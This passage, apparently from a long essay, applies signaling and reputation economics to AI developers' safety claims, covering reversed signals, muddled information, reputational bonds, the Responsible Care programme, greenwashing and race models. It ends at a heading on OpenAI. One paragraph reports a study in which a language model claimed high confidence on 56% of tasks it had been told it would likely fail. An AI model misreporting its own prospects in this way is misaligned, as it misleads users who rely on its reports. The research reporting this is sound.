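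A sincere developer could respond by doing more, as Spence's more able workers do when employers demand more education. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate the share of the reward that this uses up. In a standard version of Spence's model, the share is β/(β + σ), where β is the percentage by which the reward rises when the audience thinks a sender is 1% better, and σ is the percentage by which any given signal costs less for a sender that really is 1% better. In the textbook case, both equal 1 and signaling uses up half the reward. If σ were only 0.25, it would use up 80%.

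The size of the reward doesn't appear in this formula, because doubling the reward doubles both what senders gain and what they spend. Safety claims can therefore stay informative even when returns are large, as long as developers can always do more and any given effort is less of a burden for the more sincere ones. There are reasons to doubt the second condition.

### Where a reversal could come from

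When returns as well as costs can differ, an insincere developer profits more from a claim than a sincere one if its return minus (*f* + *pL*) exceeds the sincere developer's return minus *h*. Several differences between developers might cause this. No published study seems to have measured any of them for AI companies, so the case for each rests mostly on reasoning.

A promise costs a developer more if it intends to keep it. Suppose two developers promise not to release a model until outside testers have finished with it. The sincere one delays its release by three weeks and loses $30 million in sales. The insincere one plans to cut the testing short whenever a rival is about to launch, so it loses little unless somebody finds out. A sincere developer might even refuse to sign because it foresees cases where keeping the promise would do harm, such as when a security fix has to go out the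 same day. The signatories would then exclude some of the most scrupulous developers.

A sincere developer can earn less because it is careful not to exaggerate. If a customer asks whether a model is safe, a scrupulous developer might reply that its tests found nothing dangerous but covered only some of the ways people will use the model. A less scrupulous one would just say yes. Suppose the careful answer brings in $60 million and the plain yes $100 million, and the chance of exposure is 20%. Faking then costs $50 million and sincerity $30 million, so the insincere developer makes $50 million and the sincere one $30 million. The insincere developer now makes more, even though faking costs more than sincerity.

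A developer that cares about safety may still be dishonest, however. Its leaders might exaggerate because they sincerely believe the world is safer if customers buy from them instead of a careless rival. Scruples cause a reversal only if the developers that care most about safety also tend to be the most careful about what they say.

Exaggeration may also be harder to punish when the audience trusts the speaker. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is of completing each task, and earns a fee only if she then hands the task over. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report, so a dishonest agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation.

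Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it how likely it really was to succeed at each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This result concerns a model's reports about its own work, but the reasoning about trust also applies to companies. If outsiders excuse a trusted developer's accidents as honest mistakes, a good reputation lowers the expected penalty for faking.

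Publishing bad results could also cost a sincere developer money. A sincere developer looks hard for dangerous behaviour in its models and reports what it finds, while an insincere one runs fewer tests and publishes a cleaner report. A buyer who compares the two reports without checking how much testing each developer did will prefer the insincere developer's model. Officials may also be quicker to restrict the sincere developer's model. But a frightening report impresses some customers, so disclosure may not lower a developer's return overall.

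Recruits attracted by a reputation for safety might be worth more to an insincere developer, which can use them all to build products faster. Suppose the reputation brings each developer 50 extra engineers, each of whom could add $2 million a year to profits by building products. The insincere developer assigns all 50 to products and earns an extra $100 million a year, while the sincere one assigns half to safety and earns an extra $50 million. The insincere developer therefore gains twice as much profit from the same reputation, and perhaps a lead over its rival.

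This is probably the weakest of these arguments for a reversal. The sincere developer wanted the safety work done and would otherwise have had to pay for it, so by its own standards it hasn't lost the other $50 million. The insincere developer's recruits might also leave once they saw what they were working on, and a few might talk to journalists, which would make exposure more likely.

### Would a sincere developer do the work anyway?

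The main objection is that *h* is small, because a sincere developer wants some of the safety anyway. Suppose a testing programme costs $30 million and the developer thinks the added safety is worth $20 million, even if nobody hears of it. Making and keeping the claim then has a net cost of only $10 million. The insincere developer spends the same amount on appearances, so faking costs more if there is any chance of exposure. If the sincere developer valued the programme at more than $30 million, it would already be running it, and *h* would be close to zero.

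Claims about what a developer already does are therefore unlikely to be reversed signals. They may still be uninformative, because an insincere developer will make them too if *R* is large enough. The objection is weaker for commitments that are burdensome and add little safety. A sincere developer gets no private benefit from giving rivals useful technical details, or from waiting 90 days when it believes 30 would have been enough. If it keeps its word, it bears the full burden of these commitments, while an insincere developer can skip whatever outsiders don't check.

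A reversal is therefore most plausible for promises that restrict a developer a lot, protect the public only a little, and are hard for outsiders to verify. Such promises may well exist in AI, but they are probably a minority of safety claims. Most claims seem to cost both kinds of developer little, so pooling is the more likely problem.

### Why a reversed signal tends to collapse

The audience for a fully reversed signal has a reason to stop paying for it. In the example with a 5% chance of exposure and a return of $25 million, only the insincere developer makes the claim. Once customers realized this, they would pay nothing extra for the claim and might avoid anyone who made it. Faking would then cost $20 million and earn nothing, so the insincere developer would drop the claim too. A fully reversed signal can last only if someone keeps paying for the claim regardless of what it reveals.

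Some buyers and officials might reward a safety claim without considering which sorts of developer tend to make it. A company's purchasing department may use a checklist that awards points for having a published safety policy, whatever the policy contains. The clerk who fills in the checklist has no reason to ask which sorts of developer tend to publish one. Consumers may not have thought about it either, since someone choosing a chatbot has little to gain from reading safety policies. An official who has to announce an agreement with industry needs companies to sign it, and their signatures are useful to that official even if they are no evidence of the companies' conduct.

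Something close to a reversed signal occurred on the web in the 2000s, when a company called TRUSTe let websites display a seal if they met its standards for handling personal data. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compared sites with and without the seal, using a separate dataset on website safety. In a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites, Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe did little to check whether applicants were trustworthy, so the seal attracted the sites that most needed it.

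TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change its site, policies or practices first. This doesn't really answer Edelman, because applicants could have improved and still been worse than the sites that never applied. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which supplied the safety ratings. Even if the figures are accurate, 94.6% of the sites with the seal were safe, so a visitor who trusted it would seldom have learned from experience not to.

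### How rewards muddle a signal

Real developers differ in more than sincerity. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study senders who vary in two traits. The first is a sender's natural action, which is what it would do if nobody drew conclusions from its behavior. The second is its gaming ability, which determines how easily it can do more than that to impress. In their slides for a 2020 talk, gaming ability also covers how much a sender stands to gain and how willing it is to cheat.

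In the simplest version, a sender's visible effort equals its natural action plus the product of its gaming ability and the reward per unit of effort. Suppose a sincere developer has a natural action of 6 and a gaming ability of 1, and an insincere one has a natural action of 2 and a gaming ability of 5.

| Reward per unit of visible effort | Sincere developer's visible effort | Insincere developer's visible effort |
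|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |

Without a reward, visible effort shows exactly how careful each developer is. At a reward of 1 the two look equally careful, and at a reward of 2 the insincere developer looks more careful. Here a larger reward reverses the order, even though the audience offers both developers the same reward, because the insincere developer responds to it more strongly. This is a difference in cost, which the simpler model also requires.

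With many senders, visible effort gradually becomes less informative about natural actions and more informative about gaming ability as the reward rises. If the two traits are unrelated and vary equally, visible effort explains all of the variation in natural actions when the reward is 0, half of it when the reward is 1, and a fifth when the reward is 2.

An audience that notices this will cut the reward. At a reward of 1, each extra unit of visible effort indicates only half a unit of natural effort, so the reward is too high. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* puts the equilibrium at about 0.68, where the reward equals the natural effort indicated by each extra unit of visible effort. More visible effort still indicates more natural effort at that point, but it explains only 68% of the variation in natural effort.

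The same thing happens if the less careful senders are better at gaming. Frankel and Kartik consider this plausible for online sellers, since those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on quality. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two traits, their formula makes greater visible effort a bad sign once the reward passes 2. But an audience that adjusted to the evidence would settle at a reward of about 0.76, where greater effort is still a good sign. So greater effort becomes a bad sign only if the audience rewards it too much and fails to notice, though some loss of information can last even when everyone understands the situation.

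Frankel and Kartik also find that showing a signal to new observers can make it less informative for the old ones. Safety claims reach many audiences at once. Suppose only a regulator reads a developer's test reports at first, and then investors and recruits start reading them too. The developer now has more to gain from a good report, so the regulator learns less from it, even though the regulator's own rewards for a good report haven't changed.

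Frankel and Kartik's remedy is to commit in advance to giving the signal less weight than it seems to deserve. In their example, the best reward is 0.59 instead of 0.68, which reduces gaming enough to cut the average squared error in judging senders by about 9%. A government could adopt such a rule for its contracts, but competing buyers can't easily do so. If safety claims are somewhat informative, a buyer that ignores part of that information will choose worse than its competitors, and its restraint alone will hardly change how developers behave.

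Gans and Kominers show in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that when evaluations set prices, making a metric harder, but not impossible, to game can lead to more gaming. This happens when gaming accounts for most of the variation in the metric to begin with, because the market's trust in the metric then rises faster than the scope for gaming falls. It doesn't happen when evaluations fill a fixed number of places by rank. If they are right, a better safety benchmark might increase gaming where customers pay more for each extra point, but not where a ministry uses it to pick the three best developers.

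### Praise as a reward

Developers and the people who run them may want admiration as well as money. Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* models people who do good for three reasons: they care about the cause, they receive some material reward, and they want others to think well of them. Observers see only how much good they do, which reflects all three motives combined. Increasing the material reward makes their behavior better evidence of how much they want the reward and weaker evidence of how much they care about the cause.

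When a good deed starts to turn a profit, what it suggests about a person can change abruptly, from a lack of greed to greed. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30% did, but the figure returned to 53% when the women could pass the fee on to a charity. Men's answers changed much less (28%, 37% and 33%). Bénabou and Tirole suggest this is because being seen as caring matters more to women.

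The corresponding point for a developer is where a safety claim starts to earn more than it costs. The public might therefore change how it reads such claims quite suddenly, when people realise that caution has become profitable. However, people already expect companies to seek profit, so discovering that a company has profited may damage its reputation less than it would a blood donor's.

Rewarding people with praise instead of money doesn't avoid the problem, because people differ in how much they want praise. The more publicity a good deed gets, the more observers suspect that the person did it for the publicity. Bénabou and Tirole show that once publicity is high, its total effect on behaviour grows only with the cube root of the amount of publicity. Eight times as much attention would only double the incentive to do good. Awards and rankings for AI safety would presumably have the same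 limit, since the developers that care most about their image would compete hardest for them.

Praise can still keep nearly every developer making the same claim. Suppose developers' concern for safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and the least concerned 10% stay silent. Those that make the claim then average 0.55 and the silent ones 0.05, so making the claim hardly distinguishes a developer, but staying silent badly damages its reputation. If only the most concerned 10% made the claim, they would average 0.95 and the rest 0.45. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so a developer has as strong a reason to make the claim when it is common as when it is rare, even though a common claim gives outsiders almost no information about the developers that make it.

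### When higher stakes improve a signal

The theory of muddled information assumes that observers care only about the natural action. If gaming takes a skill that they also value, higher stakes could make a signal more informative. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found that this happened in Brazil. The ENEM, a national exam, originally measured the quality of high schools, so students had little reason to prepare for it. Between 2009 and 2017, the country's federal universities, which are free and very selective, switched from their own entrance exams to the ENEM at different times. Reyes and colleagues could therefore compare similar students who took the same exam when the stakes were low and when they were high.

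The gap in scores between private and public school students grew by about 10%, as critics of entrance exams would have predicted, and it grew especially for private schools that taught to the test. But scores also became better predictors of who would stay at university and graduate. The correlations rose by 10 to 30%, so a correlation of 0.30, for example, would rise to between 0.33 and 0.39. They also rose among students on the same degree courses, so admission to better universities doesn't fully explain the increase. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students had only recently started work.

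The likely reason is that students prepared for the exam by learning. Private school students improved across a wide range of skills, and they tended to improve most in those that best predicted success at university. Similarly, a developer that wants to do well in an outside test of whether its model helps people build weapons may have to learn how to stop the model from helping. Its wish to impress would then make the model safer, and its score would be some evidence of the developer's competence.

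That depends on who sets the test. Brazilian students could not write or mark their own exams, whereas developers run most of their own safety tests and can make them easier. Reyes and colleagues could also check the scores against what happened to the students years later, but outsiders have no comparable record of how careful each developer turned out to be. The study is a good argument for raising the stakes on broad outside tests, but it gives little support to rewarding a developer's own statements.

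### When a trusted developer says less

In all these models, a developer that says nothing about safety looks worse than one that makes a believable claim. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 1998) describes conditions under which the best senders instead do better by keeping quiet, which is called countersignalling. In its example, a job applicant decides whether to mention good school grades. Applicants of low, medium and high productivity are equally common and worth 100, 600 and 900 to the employer. Mentioning good grades is free for medium and high applicants but costs low ones 600, because they would have to lie and might be caught.

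The employer also hears from the applicant's former boss, who always recommends high applicants, recommends medium applicants half the time, and never recommends low ones. Suppose the employer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades.

| Applicant | Reward for mentioning grades, after costs | Average reward for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 100 |
| Medium | 600 | 500 |
| High | 600 | 900 |

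Medium applicants mention their grades because, if they stay silent and the boss's report is bad, the employer will take them for low applicants. High applicants face no such risk, so they stay silent and rely on the report. Each kind of applicant does what the employer expects, so the employer has no reason to revise those expectations. Feltovich and colleagues tested two versions of such a game on volunteers. Hardly any high types stayed silent in the version without outside information, but many learned to do so in the version with it.

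A developer with an excellent record might similarly gain by leaving out the slogans and pledges that a middling rival needs. But countersignalling works only if the audience has another source of information, like the former boss. That source can be imperfect. In the example, high applicants could still safely stay silent if a quarter of them got bad recommendations and a quarter of low applicants got good ones. Outsiders know so little about how careful AI developers are that few developers could rely on silence. A developer might stay quiet with expert evaluators who have seen its work and still make prominent claims to the public.

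Silence is also hard to interpret, because the best and worst applicants both choose it. *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, by Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022), extends this to cases where better types have a signalling advantage only up to a point. Weaker types' actions then reveal their quality, but among stronger types, two different types choose the same action. Signalling rises with quality at first and then falls. If sincerity works like this, an outsider who sees a developer make fairly modest claims can't tell whether it is moderately or very sincere.

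Eagerness can be a bad sign even without a second source of information. In the model in *Overeagerness* (Sadowski, 2016), weaker candidates try harder because they have less to fall back on if they fail. In Sadowski's example, a good bank advertising a loan can also rely on word of mouth, so it can leave out the free gifts that a bad bank adds to get noticed. By the same logic, a developer with mediocre models would talk most about safety, since it has little else to sell. Anthropic fits that prediction badly, because it has emphasised safety more than its rivals while selling some of the best models.

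Dishonest agents can also feign modesty. In the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, if every dishonest agent reports high confidence, the user concludes that an agent reporting low confidence must be honest, and gives it the next task. A dishonest agent can therefore gain by admitting doubt now and exaggerating later. But unless the user thinks most agents are dishonest, it won't play down its chances on a task it expects to complete. If the public came to think most AI developers were dishonest, an insincere one might benefit from confessing to a flaw it didn't have.

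## Can a profitable reputation keep its owner honest?

Insincere developers want the profit from a reputation for safety as much as sincere ones do, but that profit also gives a developer something to lose. If the reputation earns money every year until outsiders catch the developer breaking a promise, the future profit works like a deposit, called a reputational bond, that the developer forfeits if caught.

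The bond doesn't depend on good motives. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that managers care only about money and "place no value on honesty per se", and ask when such managers would still keep their promises. Buyers in their model can't judge quality before paying. But as soon as a firm cheats one buyer, all the others hear of it and never pay that firm for high quality again.

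Even such well-informed buyers can't keep a firm honest if competition has pushed its price down to its costs. The firm then makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing by cheating today's customers. It will keep its word only if honest sales bring in more than they cost, year after year. Klein and Leffler compare the extra amount buyers pay to "protection money", and trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many equally skilled workmen because people trusted them with precious metals. In their model, buyers should expect low quality when the price barely covers the cost of high quality.

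When sincere and insincere developers pool by making the same safety claim, outsiders can't infer their motives from it. But if a large enough bond backs the claim, even an insincere developer will do what it promised, so customers who care only about its conduct can rely on the claim.

### How much cheating a reputation can deter

Let π be the extra profit that a developer's good name brings each year, and *r* the rate at which the developer discounts future money. A payment of π every year from next year onwards is worth π/*r* today. Breaking a promise brings a one-off gain of *G*, but there is a probability *p* that outsiders find out and the extra profit stops for good. The expected loss is *p*π/*r*, so the developer keeps its promise when

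*G* < *p*π/*r*.

If π is $10 million and *r* is 10%, the reputation is worth $100 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the reputation deters any lapse that would gain the developer less than $50 million. With a 5% chance, it deters only lapses that would gain less than $5 million. A developer that faces a new temptation every year makes the same comparison each time.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the same condition by considering a seller tempted to "milk" its reputation by cutting quality and leaving the market before buyers notice. To prevent this, the yearly premium must be at least *r* times what the seller would save. If buyers discover the true quality only with probability *p*, the premium must be larger, in proportion to 1/*p*. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after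 purchase. In both this working paper and the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), the premium also repays the seller for building its reputation. Some of what Anthropic earns from its reputation may therefore be a return on earlier sacrifices.

A developer's π is much smaller than its total profit. If customers buy its model because it writes the best code and would stay after a broken safety promise, the profit from those customers isn't part of the bond. Business customers seem to pay little extra for efforts to prevent a catastrophe, so the bond behind promises to make those efforts may be small. But a scandal could bring lawsuits and drive away customers who never paid extra for safety, so the loss might exceed π/*r*.

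For Klein and Leffler, collateral also includes any investment a firm can't recover if its customers leave, such as an expensive sign with its name on it. A safety brand fits this description well, unlike chips and data centres, which a disgraced developer could rent to a rival.

### Races and short horizons

A race between developers raises *G*. Skipping three weeks of testing may save a developer little more than the testers' wages when no rival is close, but it may decide who wins the customers when a rival is about to launch. The race doesn't make the developer's reputation more valuable, so the developer may break a promise it has kept for years the first time that keeping it becomes expensive.

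A developer that expects transformative AI soon (AI that changes the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did) may doubt that today's reputation will still matter afterwards, and so may care less about profits that are years away. This has a similar effect to raising *r*. The table starts from the $100 million reputation and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of the reputation | Largest gain deterred at a 50% chance of detection | At a 5% chance |
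|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $100 million | $50 million | $5 million |
| The extra profit grows by 5% a year | $200 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Detection takes five years longer | $62 million | $31 million | $3.1 million |
| Each year there is a 30% chance that the reputation stops mattering | $17.5 million | $8.8 million | $0.9 million |

Klein and Leffler point out that growth strengthens the bond, and leading AI developers have grown very fast. But if a developer puts a 30% yearly chance on transformative AI, and thinks its reputation would be worthless afterwards, the bond loses more than four-fifths of its value to that developer.

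*Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay.

A known end date would destroy the bond. Klein and Leffler explain that in its last year of business, a firm has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat. Buyers foresee this and pay only for low quality that year. Since honesty the year before can't earn the firm a better price in its last year, it has no reason to be honest then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the present. Nobody knows when, or whether, transformative AI will arrive, so a bond can survive in a weaker form. It will be weakest for a developer that believes it is about to build such a system, and that developer's promises matter most.

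A legal minimum can help by lowering *G*. In Shapiro's model, a higher minimum standard leaves a firm less to gain by cutting quality while buyers still trust its reputation. Suppose careful testing costs $60 million and the legal minimum costs $10 million, so cutting back to the minimum saves $50 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the $100 million reputation deters cutting back only if the saving is no more than $20 million, so the developer cuts back. If the law required $45 million of testing, the saving would fall to $15 million and the developer would do the full $60 million. A law that requires less than the best practice can therefore still protect it, as long as developers obey the law.

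### Why catastrophic safety is close to a credence good

The chance of detection depends on when buyers can judge what they bought. They can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before they pay, and judge experience goods, such as wine, by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, credit this classification to Phillip Nelson and the term "credence goods" to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who introduced it in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Economists have since used the term in two senses. In one, buyers can see the result but can't tell whether they needed what they were sold. A car owner can tell whether a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed the new parts. In the other, buyers can't check what they got even afterwards, such as whether any dolphins died for tuna sold as dolphin-friendly.

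AI models have qualities of every kind. A company can check before buying whether a model writes working code, and it may learn within months whether an AI agent tends to delete files. Protection from a catastrophe is more like the tuna. A careful developer might have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless one a 1% chance. If someone starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be either, ten years without a catastrophe should raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 52%.

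If only a catastrophe could expose carelessness, *p* would be the extra risk of 0.9 percentage points, and a $100 million reputation would deter carelessness only if the developer gained no more than $900,000 a year from it. Near misses, leaked documents and outside tests can expose a careless developer sooner, so safety from catastrophe isn't a pure credence good. But nearly all of the reputation's deterrent effect depends on those sources of information.

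Rogerson (1983) shows in *Reputation and Product Quality* that reputation can reward good firms even when buyers can't judge quality perfectly after using a product. Good firms disappoint fewer customers, so fewer leave and more new customers hear about the firms. This works for faults that turn up often enough for customers to compare firms, but catastrophes are too rare for that.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the effect of reputation directly, in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Customers needed either a minor or a major treatment, and only the seller knew which. The experiment had 16 versions, which varied in whether the rules obliged sellers to provide a sufficient treatment (liability), whether customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether customers could choose among several sellers.

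Liability made the market much more efficient, while letting sellers build reputations had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often provided too little. Dulleck and colleagues contrast the reputation result with an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation did make a market for experience goods more efficient.

It was easier for reputation to keep sellers honest in this laboratory than it is in AI because customers found out when a treatment had failed. But each customer knew only their own history with a seller, which made reputation less effective, while news of an AI developer's lapse would spread. This second difference may not matter much, since Huck and colleagues found that buyers who could see every seller's whole record did no better than those who knew only how a seller had treated them.

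### A promise without inspectors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a test outside the laboratory. The industry's association started it in October 1989, after the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to about 14% within a decade. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. They had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each company decided by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, no outside check was required, and for at least the first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

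In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Large plants emit more and some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. They counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted.

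Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as expected of companies with a reputation to protect. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made members improve faster.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reports a worse result, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership of Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel between three and four years of progress. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members would not isolate the effect of membership. The study addresses this partly by using firms' membership of the association before Responsible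 Care existed.

King and Lenox suggest how membership could do harm. A shared standard makes firms look alike, which shields poor performers from outside pressure. After an accident, a member can also cite the programme as proof that it followed accepted practice. A firm that feels safer from criticism may then make less effort.

Not everyone accepts such findings. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a long academic dispute in which some researchers find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others find them useless or harmful. The programme also changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes defenders who said it had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005. King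 himself later reported better results. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he and his colleagues found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, and that the programme had raised chemical firms' share prices by calming the public.

The early failure fits the theory of the bond. Outsiders seldom checked on member companies, and companies that fell short kept their membership. The public also blamed the whole industry for any one company's accidents. If a lapse did $100 million of damage to a reputation that 160 members shared equally, the firm responsible would bear only $625,000.

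Frontier developers are in a better position in this respect, because there are few of them and most have well-known names of their own, but their precautions are harder to measure. Chemical companies had to report their emissions, and King and Lenox still needed elaborate statistics to tell which companies were dirty. There is no comparable public record of AI developers' precautions. A safety accord whose signatories only assessed themselves would therefore deserve little trust. The independent audits in the White House accord of September 2026 address this weakness, provided that the auditors see enough and that failing an audit has consequences for the signatory.

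### What greenwashing research adds

More auditing doesn't always make firms more candid. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) explains a 2011 model by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell in which a firm greenwashes by publishing its good environmental news and withholding the bad, under the threat of an audit. In a simple AI version with made-up figures, a developer has a good test result that would raise the value of its reputation by $30 million and a bad one that would lower it by $40 million. If it publishes only the good result and an auditor finds the bad one, it loses $100 million.

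| What the developer publishes | Expected gain at a 20% chance of an audit | At a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good result | $10 million | −$20 million |
| Both results | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |

The developer publishes the half-truth when audits are rare and nothing when they are common. Frequent audits therefore prevent the misleading claim, but outsiders still don't learn about the bad result. The developer would publish both results only if silence cost it more than $10 million, either because the law required publication or because its audience took silence as a bad sign. A reputational bond has the same limit, since it can hold a developer only to claims the developer has chosen to make.

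Some greenwashers do seem to be penalised. *DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to separate green slogans from real measures in 9,369 annual reports by Chinese companies, and found that greenwashing was associated with environmental penalties. The link was weaker for large companies and for those that had accumulated green assets, which Xu and colleagues suggest may act as a "credibility shield". The link might also be weaker for large companies because they have better lawyers or cleaner factories. But if a good reputation does make people less suspicious, it both raises π and lowers *p*. A developer whose reputation became twice as profitable but a third as likely to be found undeserved would have a weaker bond than before.

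Raters must also agree on what counts as breaking a promise. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki studied 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industrials and utilities in 2023. They measured each company's greenwashing as its climate disclosure score minus its emissions performance score, both put on a common scale within its sector. When they used disclosure ratings from the organisation CDP, the gap was 0.78 points wider for companies in flagship share indexes such as the FTSE 100 than for other companies, and index membership was the most reliable sign of greenwashing. When they replaced the CDP ratings with the data company LSEG's environmental scores for the same companies, the difference was only 0.02 points.

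The two versions of the gap had a correlation of only 0.54. Greater use of renewable energy was correlated with a narrower gap under both ratings (−0.31 and −0.26). Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki take this as a sign that costly measures are harder to fake, but buying renewable power also directly lowers the emissions they used to measure performance.

AI safety has no measure as simple as tonnes of carbon dioxide, so raters will probably disagree at least as much. A developer that one evaluator accuses of breaking its word can quote another that gave it a good score. Customers who can't tell which evaluator is right may do nothing, in which case the developer keeps most of its bond.

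### Does rewarded safety spread?

The bond concerns whether one developer keeps its own promises. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a more ambitious case for profitable safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that if a developer gains recruits, customers or goodwill by taking a precaution, its rivals will copy the precaution to keep up, and the whole industry will become safer whatever anyone's motives.

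The argument is plausible for precautions that outsiders can see, which are mostly the ones customers reward. A rival can match a published safety framework with its own within months, but whether it also copies the conduct behind the framework depends on *p*. Copying also has mixed effects on the bond. A developer that no longer stands out may earn less extra profit from its caution, and so have less to lose. But it might lose more customers if it is exposed, because they can more easily switch to rivals that offer the same precautions.

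The race to be first, however, gives firms a reason to put less into safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks, gains a great deal. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever causes it. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Firms may even keep racing when they expect the outcome to be bad on average, since dropping out wouldn't protect them from a rival's catastrophe. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

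A much simpler race, with invented payoffs, shows how this can happen. Two developers, A and B, each split their effort between speed and safety. A developer's chance of finishing first equals its share of the total effort put into speed. The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe equals the percentage of its own effort put into speed. Winning safely is worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs each developer $100 billion.

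| Situation | A's effort on speed | B's effort on speed | Chance of catastrophe | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commits to anything | 20% | 20% | 20% | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| A commits to 10% and keeps its word | 10% | 15.5% | 13% | $22 billion | $38 billion |
| A commits to 10%, then secretly speeds up | 18% | 15.5% | 17% | $27 billion | $22 billion |

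B slows down in the second row because A is less of a threat, which lets B be more careful. Both gain, but B gains much more. This is a sort of race to the top, and it doesn't depend on customers rewarding safety.

It does require B to believe A. Once B has slowed down, A can gain another $5.3 billion by secretly speeding up, and if B expects that, it has no reason to slow down. A's reputation could make the commitment believable, but only if it is worth enough to A. With a discount rate of 10% and a 50% chance of detection, the reputation would have to earn A just over $1 billion a year, rising to more than $10 billion a year if the chance of detection is 5%.

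The example also bears on whether a careful developer should join the race to influence the others by its conduct. If a third developer enters and races like the other two, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 20% to 25%. If it puts only 10% of its effort into speed and sticks to that, the others put in 22% each and the chance is 19.8%, almost the same as before it entered. Other payoffs would give other numbers, and a real newcomer might share safety research that helps its rivals. Still, its entry lowers the risk only if its good example more than makes up for the extra competition.

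Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, are more optimistic about voluntary promises, as long as someone punishes those who break them. In their model, pairs of developers race for a prize, and each tends to copy strategies that have worked for others. Skipping precautions makes a developer faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains. Before racing, the two can agree to take precautions, and a developer that breaks the agreement may be slowed down as a penalty. A developer that never agreed can skip precautions without penalty.

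In Han and colleagues' main examples, a developer that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast as one that takes them. When the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, two developers would do better if both were safe, but the unsafe strategy spreads without commitments or penalties. Adding commitments and an effective penalty makes safe behaviour dominate in most of this range. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promise to be safe and then break their word. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation could be an effective punishment.

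Two assumptions probably make voluntary promises work better in the model than they would in the real industry. The first is that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so in the model risk-taking is good for society whenever it benefits the racers on average. The second is that developers always find out when a partner has broken an agreement, which amounts to a *p* of 100%. Real developers rarely see each other's testing, so an agreement between them would need inspectors that all of them were willing to admit.

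## What have AI developers lost when they fell short of their safety claims?

A reputational bond deters a developer from breaking its word only if the developer loses something when outsiders catch it. Critics have accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of falling short of their safety claims, so there is now some evidence of what happens to developers after such accusations. Some of these claims were definite promises, and others were closer to a general attitude.

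### OpenAI's promise of computing power

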